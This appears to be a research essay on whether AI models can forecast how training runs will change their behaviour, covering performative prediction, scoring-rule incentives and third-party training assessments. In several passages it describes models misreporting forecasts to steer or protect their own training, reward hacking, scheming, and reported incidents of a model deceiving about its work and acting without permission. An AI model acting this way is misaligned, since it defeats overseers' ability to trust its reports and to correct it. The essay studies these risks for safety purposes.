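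Comparing features is most clearly better than asking the model directly when nobody knows what to ask about. Goodfire found a group of Dolci examples that rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A developer would be unlikely to have written a test for that, and a model asked to list likely side effects probably wouldn't have suggested it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) also finds harmful behaviours that nobody has named. It does this by grouping differences in activations, and it traces the behaviours to training examples. However, Chen and colleagues class it among the methods that developers apply after training.

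### If activations predict an effect that the model misses

Suppose that injecting activations correctly predicts that a model will come to prefer pandas, but the model reads the same number lists and predicts no change. The model might have the information but fail to report it, as Blandfort and Pawar suspect happens with some current behaviour. Developers could then try to train the model to report it, much as introspection adapters train models to describe what they have already learned.

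Alternatively, the model may never have the information when it answers. The injection method averages activations over the whole dataset and then measures their effect on other questions. A model that reads some examples and writes a percentage doesn't run that experiment. In that case the activations would still be useful to developers, but accurate predictions from them would not show that the model knew the answer and failed to express it.

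Activations can also seem to reveal hidden information when they only reflect something visible in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes classifiers that used a model's activations to predict whether its written conclusions were correct. With careful labelling, ten simple properties of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model did (AUROC of about 0.95 versus 0.82). Researchers should therefore check whether simple properties of the training data predict the effect of training as well as activations do before they conclude that the activations contain information missing from the model's reports.

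No published study appears to have compared predictions from activations with models' self-forecasts on the same training runs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect the data instead of asking the models they were going to fine-tune. Chen and colleagues found that self-forecasts were close to chance, but they used different datasets.

Number lists would make a good test, because a reader can infer almost nothing about their effect from their content, and the effect usually doesn't transfer to a different model. Researchers could ask Qwen3-14B which of several animals a set of lists would make it prefer, ask another model the same question about Qwen, and run the injection method with α fixed beforehand. If only Qwen's answer beat chance, that would be strong evidence that it has privileged access to a training effect. Developers would have a reason to measure activations instead of relying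 on the model's answer if only the injection method beat chance, at least for this kind of data.

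## When a forecast changes the outcome or is not honest

Developers who relied on forecasts would change or cancel training runs because of them, and the forecasts might end up in training data. A forecast could then change the outcome it predicts, and a model might gain from giving an inaccurate one.

### Forecasts that move their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

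Suppose that a model's failure rate after an RL run is 10% plus half the announced forecast. If the forecast is 10%, the rate is 15%. Announcing 15% for an identical run leads to 17.5%, and announcing 17.5% leads to 18.75%. Only a forecast of 20% comes true, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated correction converges to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is weak enough and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. In this example, each correction halves the remaining error but requires another training run.

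The fixed point doesn't get the best score. If the forecaster announces p, the failure rate is q = 0.1 + 0.5p, and the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.3p.

Announcing 20% scores 0.16. Announcing 0% scores better, at 0.10, even though the true rate is then 10%, because the low forecast makes failures rarer and rare failures bring a smaller average penalty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once announced. For yes-or-no questions, the paper gives scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but they penalise errors at some probabilities far more heavily than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring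 rule can guarantee that closeness.

There can also be several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should publish.

In other cases no forecast can be correct. Suppose a recipe always produces a fault unless developers repair it, and they repair it whenever the forecast probability of a fault is above 50%. The fault then occurs only when the forecast is 50% or lower. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, recommend a separate forecast for each action. In this example, the forecasts should be 100% if developers leave the recipe alone and 0% if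 they repair it, and both are correct whichever action they choose. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the developers' action. If the forecast also enters the training data, the question has to specify that too.

### Text about AI behaviour in the training data

Forecasts are text about how AI systems behave, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text changes the models trained on it. The paper compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

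The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to some of these scenarios but not others.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
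| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to new scenarios, while text about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. After SFT and DPO, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly in 9% of the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the bad examples did not act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues did not use RL, and they trained each model only once.

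Descriptions can also affect reward hacking. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on documents that discuss reward hacking by Claude without demonstrating it. In the largest model, the rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude often reward hacks, and fell to 3.5% after documents that said it never does. The effect was much smaller after more realistic further training.

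RL may weaken such effects considerably. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, then applied SFT and RL on tasks such as maths and coding. The good and bad documents still had different effects on the model's behaviour in the original scenarios, but these effects were smaller. It found no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and agent tasks.

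Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily override what a model has read. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about trading-ship dispatchers who put a charter of rules before profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In another model, the charter text raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by RL without written reasoning.

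These experiments used hundreds of thousands of documents or more, so a single forecast in the training data is unlikely to change a model much. Developers can also easily keep forecasts out of the data. How developers react to a forecast will probably influence the outcome more than its presence in the training data.

### Rewarding a model for accurate self-forecasts

Training a model to predict itself can change its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found. A reward for accuracy could push the change in a particular direction. If a behaviour occurs with probability p and the model honestly forecasts p, its expected Brier score is

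p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero at 0% or 100%. A model can therefore improve its score without forecasting any better, by making its behaviour more predictable. A model that always hacks its reward scores as well as one that never does, if both predict their behaviour correctly. This incentive pushes behaviour towards the nearer extreme, so it would reduce a hacking rate of 30% but increase one of 70%.

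The size of this incentive depends on what researchers score. If they compare the forecast with the behaviour's rate in n independent samples, an honest forecast has an expected error of p(1 − p)/n. At a rate of 50%, that is 0.00125 with 200 samples, compared with 0.25 with one. But if they score a forecast of whether a run will push a behaviour past some threshold, each run gives only one yes-or-no outcome, and the full incentive remains.

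Small neural networks do make themselves easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews and also to predict some of their own activations. Training minimised

w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × (predicted activations − actual activations)²,

where the second term is an average over the activations, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task. Both the predictions and the activations depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term by changing either. The networks became simpler by two measures of complexity, and usually more so when self-prediction had a higher weight.

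*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model trained to make its behaviour and its stated rules agree. When the training adjusted the behaviour to fit the rules, the accuracy of a predictor that never saw the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. When it adjusted the stated rules instead, the predictor's accuracy was almost unchanged, at 73.2%. This suggests that developers can avoid much of the problem by not using the forecasting reward to train the behaviour itself.

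The training method also affects whether a learner exploits such an incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy task in which a learner predicts two random numbers. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable later. Learners given ordinary training made the intended predictions. Learners trained with an added outer loop, which repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, often manipulated the task. Developers who train many self-forecasters and keep the most accurate could create the same kind of selection.

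A remedy is to score forecasts on copies of the model that never receive the forecasting reward:

1. Developers save the original model and train a copy of it as the forecaster.
2. The forecaster predicts how a planned run will change the original.
3. Developers put an untouched copy of the original through the run, without showing it the forecast.
4. They compare the result with the forecast and reward only the forecaster.
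5. They use a new copy of the original for the next run.

The forecaster can't improve its score by changing its own behaviour, because the score depends on another copy's behaviour. But the forecaster still drifts away from the original model, as in Qiu's method.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a similar remedy for AI systems that only answer questions. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the system's answer, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The system is rewarded only for these unseen answers, so it has no reason to use the answers people read to manipulate anyone. Its forecasts therefore describe what would happen if nobody read them. In the example above, such a system would forecast a failure rate of 10%, but the rate would be 15% once developers announced that forecast.

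For RL, this is mostly an advantage, because developers want to know what a recipe would do if they didn't change it. But they would have to complete some runs without acting on the forecasts, including runs that the forecaster expected to go badly.

### Reasons to shade a forecast

Even a forecaster that optimises only its score can have an incentive to mislead developers who are choosing between recipes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses a case like this. Recipe A has a 50% chance of fixing a fault, and recipe B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, developers choose A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it reports a 20% chance for A and an honest 25% for B, they choose B, and its expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false, because developers never run A.

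Hudson's solution is to have several forecasters compete, scoring each relative to the others. Steering developers towards a more predictable recipe then helps all the forecasters equally, so none gains from it. Hudson's main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which would not hold if a self-forecaster had privileged access that its competitors lacked.

A model with preferences about its own training would have a stronger reason to misreport its forecasts. Suppose developers cancel any run that the model forecasts has more than a 20% chance of making it deceptive. A model that wants the run to go ahead, and believes the chance is 30%, could report 15%. This would worsen its expected Brier score by only (0.30 − 0.15)², or 0.0225. It could also exaggerate the risk of a run that would remove a trait it wanted to keep.

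It is unclear whether current models have preferences that would lead them to do this. OpenAI reports that models reasoned more about rewards and oversight as RL progressed. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a range of recent models did not try to satisfy their measured preferences. That study did not include the latest frontier models.

Forecasts can also be biased without being strategic. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports understated harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points in one evaluation. The researchers also tried a survey technique that lets respondents admit to something without revealing which item they are admitting to. It did not help where direct questions had failed, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply concealing an answer they knew. Developers could correct a constant bias by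 adjusting the forecasts, but a strategic bias would be harder to correct because it would depend on what the model stood to gain.

A model that could predict which of its behaviours a training run would reinforce might behave differently during the run to protect a trait, even if it never announced a forecast. Teaching a model to forecast could therefore make its training harder to control. Developers could reduce this risk by training the forecasting ability into an adapter and removing the adapter before the run.

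### Checking forecasts against the run

Developers can check a model's forecast of its behaviour against what happens, whereas they have no agreed measurement to compare with its report that it is distressed. When a model says that a run will make it more sycophantic, they can do the run and measure sycophancy, as Chen and colleagues did for SFT. If a model repeatedly gave a 15% chance of failure when the true chance was 30%, developers would expect 6 failures over 40 completed runs and see about 12, a noticeable gap of roughly two standard deviations. If it understated the chance this way in only 4 of the 40 forecasts, the expected gap would be 0.6 failures, which they couldn't detect.

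Forecasts about rare behaviour are also hard to check. In one of the tests by Hu and colleagues, attempts to overwrite the code that graded a programming task rose from 0.02% to 0.09% of cases. Even at the higher rate, a test of 1,000 cases would have a 41% chance of finding no such attempts, so a false forecast of "no change" would often appear correct.

Measurements taken before RL can miss differences between models that appear only after it. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about reward hacking, then gave some of them supervised fine-tuning. Those models then reasoned very little about how to obtain reward. When they were later trained with RL in an environment that encouraged hacking, the ones that had read that Claude often hacks did much more of this reasoning than the others.

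Developers can also test a forecast with the wrong measure. The two charter-trained models in the study by Baines and colleagues made very different decisions about ships, but in ordinary chat tests they knew and endorsed the charter about equally. Developers who used only the chat tests would have wrongly confirmed a forecast that the conflicting examples would have no effect.

If developers cancel a run because of a forecast, they cannot compare the forecast with the outcome, so they never learn whether the model exaggerated the risk. They could complete a random sample of such runs in isolation to find out, but some of the resulting models might be as harmful as forecast.

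## Deciding whether to start, change or stop a training run

A forecast that is often wrong can still help developers if acting on a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a real fault. The relative harm of these two errors changes as training proceeds, and so does what developers need from the forecaster.

### Where a forecast enters the work

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that before each frontier RL run, companies write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. Several senior managers would review it and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A forecast could be part of the evidence. Reviewers would need calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of runs given a 30% chance of going wrong do go wrong. They would also need to know what kind of fault to expect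 and how large it would be, because an increase in flattery calls for a different response from an increase in unauthorised access. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal to work towards and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Some faults are understood well enough that developers can follow a rule instead of relying on a forecast. The same proposal recommends that automated graders never see the model's written reasoning, which would have ruled out the training method used in the Gemini incident.

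When developers choose among several recipes, they need only the right ranking. A forecaster that overstates every risk by 20 points still ranks them correctly. *SimHack* used its simulator this way to find a task order that delayed hacking. But competing recipes often share a model and most of their tasks, so the forecaster has to predict the effect of a small change in the reward or the settings.

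Developers need to know at an early checkpoint whether a behaviour will continue to grow, because a correct warning after 80% of a run saves at most a fifth of the compute. By then they also have logs and rollouts, so a self-forecast is useful only if it adds to those. Companies do interrupt frontier runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on its latest models during the summer. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company stopped frontier training again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October. In both cases OpenAI acted on what its models had already done or seemed able to do, rather than on a forecast of how further training would change them.

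After a run, auditors can use a forecast to choose which behaviours to test. This use demands the least of the forecaster, because a false alarm only wastes the time spent on some extra tests. The forecaster still has to name behaviours that the auditors would otherwise have left out or given low priority.

### What present accuracy buys

The decomposed forecaster that Chen and colleagues built for SFT had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. Suppose a forecaster for RL did as well, and correctly classified 70% of the runs that would go wrong and 70% of those that would not. Suppose also that 22 of 100 planned runs would go wrong, which is about the share of cases in Chen and colleagues' test set where a failure emerged.

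| | Would go wrong | Would be fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15.4 | 23.4 | 38.8 |
| Not flagged | 6.6 | 54.6 | 61.2 |

The forecaster correctly flags about 15 bad runs, wrongly flags about 24 others, and misses about 7 bad runs. A flagged run has a 40% chance of going wrong and an unflagged one an 11% chance, compared with 22% for a run with no forecast. The flag gives developers some information, but they would be wrong more often than right if they assumed that a flagged run was bad.

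These numbers depend on how accurate the forecaster is on bad runs and on good ones, and even more on the share of runs that would go wrong. Balanced accuracy averages the two accuracies, so 69.7% could also mean about 60% on bad runs and 80% on good ones. The forecaster would then flag 29 runs and miss 9 bad ones. If it were instead about 80% accurate on bad runs and 60% on good ones, it would flag 49 and miss 4. If only 5 in 100 runs would go wrong, a forecaster with 70% accuracy on both kinds would flag 32 runs, and only 3 or 4 of those would be bad.

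The calculation also assumes one question per run, but Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 16 failure modes. If each question had a 30% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 99.7% of harmless runs would be flagged at least once. Real errors would overlap, so the share would be lower. Still, developers who wanted a single verdict on a run would need a stricter cutoff and would miss more faults.

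The largest assumption is that accuracy on SFT carries over to RL. The 70% also comes from an outside system with an auditor and a fitted formula. In the same benchmark, models' forecasts of their own behaviour were no better than guessing. A forecaster that flagged half of all runs at random would flag 11 bad runs and miss 11, and a flagged run would be no more likely to go wrong than any other.

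Whether 70% is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the next table, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a correct flag counts as no loss because the developers would have wanted to hold that run anyway. Holding a run means delaying it until they have checked and repaired the recipe.

| Cost of one missed failure | Start every run | Hold only flagged runs | Hold every run |
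|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 30 | 78 |
| 3 | 66 | 43 | 78 |
| 5 | 110 | 56 | 78 |
| 10 | 220 | 89 | 78 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 353 | 78 |

Following the forecaster does the least expected harm only if a missed failure is between about 1.5 and 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is lower, developers should start every run as planned, and if it is higher, they should hold every run, whatever the forecast. If the forecaster were 90% accurate both on runs that would fail and on runs that wouldn't, the upper limit would rise to about 32 times. So for the failures that overseers worry about most, a forecaster with today's accuracy could justify adding checks to a run but not skipping them.

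Instead of relying on a fixed yes-or-no forecast, developers could lower the probability of failure at which they hold a run. If a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should hold any run with a probability of failure above 1%. This requires low probabilities to be accurate. The decomposed forecaster's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, and those of unaided frontier models by 11 to 12. With errors of that size, a forecast of 1% is hard to distinguish from one of 5%.

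The harm from a false alarm also depends on how developers respond to the flag. Cancelling a large run is expensive, but having someone reread the scoring code may take only an afternoon. Suppose a company has enough auditors to examine 20 of its 100 runs closely. They can expect to examine about 8 bad runs if they choose from the flagged ones, compared with 4 or 5 if they choose at random.

### Testing the trained model instead

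Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by waiting until the model exists. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave once people use it. The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another language model checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the measured rates are the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model to see whether the forecast was right.

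The simulation was tested on models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, was right 54% of the time. With misaligned actions included, such as deceiving users about the use of a tool, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

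The simulation did less well against a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. The no-change forecast was good because many rates had hardly moved between the two models. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. Forecasts of training effects will probably have the same problem, since most behaviours may not change much in most runs.

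The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they removed that source of error, their largest error was a factor of about 2.5.

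A realistic setting also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. However, the method can't cover very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

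OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now simulates deployment as part of its safety reviews before release. These simulations require the trained model, so they can't help developers decide whether to start a run, but they could be used to test a model's forecasts of how training will change its behaviour. Before training a successor, developers could ask the current model which of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour will become more common, then compare its answers with the simulation of the new model. If the successor also had different pretraining, the test would cover all the changes between the two models, not just the effects of RL.

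OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows what a developer can lose by finding a fault this late. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes how the company scrapped the model's planned October release in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the launch was only days or weeks away, and the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. The tests kept the model from reaching the public, but OpenAI had already paid for all the training and had to turn to future models instead.

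An earlier forecast might have helped. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy". A forecaster who knew that the training was meant to make the model more persistent could have predicted that it would ask for permission less often, although it isn't public whether that part of the training caused the problem. Predicting the direction of the change would not have been enough. OpenAI presumably expected some trade-off already, but it needed to know whether the model would still meet its standard for release.

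OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It also describes a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow releases.

### Outside assessors of training runs

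Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine the training as well as the finished model. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the final model can miss scheming if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would act in other situations. Apollo is very uncertain, but thinks it likely that an earlier checkpoint would show the tendency to scheme openly, before further training hides it.

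It proposes assessments at three levels of access:

- Checkpoint evaluations test versions of the model from different points in the run, without access to the training data.
- Data inspections cover the fine-tuning examples, the RL environments and rewards, and the rollouts.
- Process reviews cover the developers' decisions, such as which warning signs they noticed and whether they repaired a faulty reward or added training to suppress the symptom.

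Apollo Research gives three reasons for using outside assessors. Developers have little commercial incentive to look for a problem that doesn't affect the product, and the public cannot check their assurances. Outside assessors can specialise in detecting scheming and apply that expertise at several companies. They can work during training, so Apollo does not expect them to delay releases. The main obstacles are that training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, and that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice, so it is unclear how to test for one.

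If developers deposited their forecasts with assessors before each stage of training, the assessors could compare them with measurements at the next checkpoint and investigate the largest differences first. Developers also couldn't quietly drop a forecast that had turned out badly. In a process review, the assessors could ask how many recipes the developers had considered before choosing one, because the lowest of a hundred risk forecasts is probably too low, for the same reason that Lin and colleagues found when they used forecasts to search for better recipes.

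One of Apollo's proposals could also be used to test self-forecasting. To limit how much confidential information it reveals, a developer would pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and share only the training data used between them. Assessors could show the earlier checkpoint the tasks and rewards that came next, ask how its behaviour would change, and check the answer by measuring the later checkpoint's behaviour. For comparison, they would also need pairs of checkpoints that behave alike and an unrelated model's answers to the same questions.

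Some assessors may soon have the material for this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will focus on the company's largest RL run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will first assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of the developers' interventions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

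### Whether small trials make self-forecasts unnecessary

Developers could skip the forecast and run a short trial with the planned tasks and reward, then audit the resulting model. A trial produces real behaviour, including habits that nobody thought to ask about, and its result doesn't depend on whether the model is honest or good at forecasting. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned RL run while it studied smaller ones.

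A rough calculation also supports running trials. Suppose a trial uses 5% of the compute of a full run and reliably exposes any fault. Trials of all 100 recipes would use as much compute as five full runs. Trials of only the 39 that the forecaster flagged would use about two full runs' worth, but 7 bad recipes would go ahead without a trial. Saving three full runs is worthwhile only if each missed failure sets the developers back, on average, by less than about half a full run. One case like GPT-6.1 Astra would probably cancel that saving.

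This argument is strong for a company planning a few large runs, but weaker when the trials themselves are dangerous. Mint reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and that many of the publicly known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. Forecasting from a description of the recipe requires no new training, and the forecaster needs no tools. Safe trials also require more than training compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, and isolating the models takes additional engineering.

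A short trial can also be falsely reassuring, because some effects appear only in a longer run. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, models usually learned a rare behaviour in runs with 80 expected successful groups, but usually didn't in runs with 10. If the full run would have 80, a trial with an eighth as many groups would therefore usually miss the behaviour. Developers could discover this by counting successful groups in the trial and extrapolating, but they would need to know which behaviour to count, and a forecaster could suggest one.

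The number of experiments is growing too. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, and its experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People still set the priorities and assess the results, but they can't examine every run closely at that pace. If a forecast takes only seconds, they could get one for every proposed experiment and use it to decide which experiments get a trial or a human reviewer.

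All of these replies support inexpensive forecasts before training, whoever makes them. Developers could ask the model that is about to be trained, or they could ask an outside model, which would have less to gain from distorting its answer because the run would not change its own weights.
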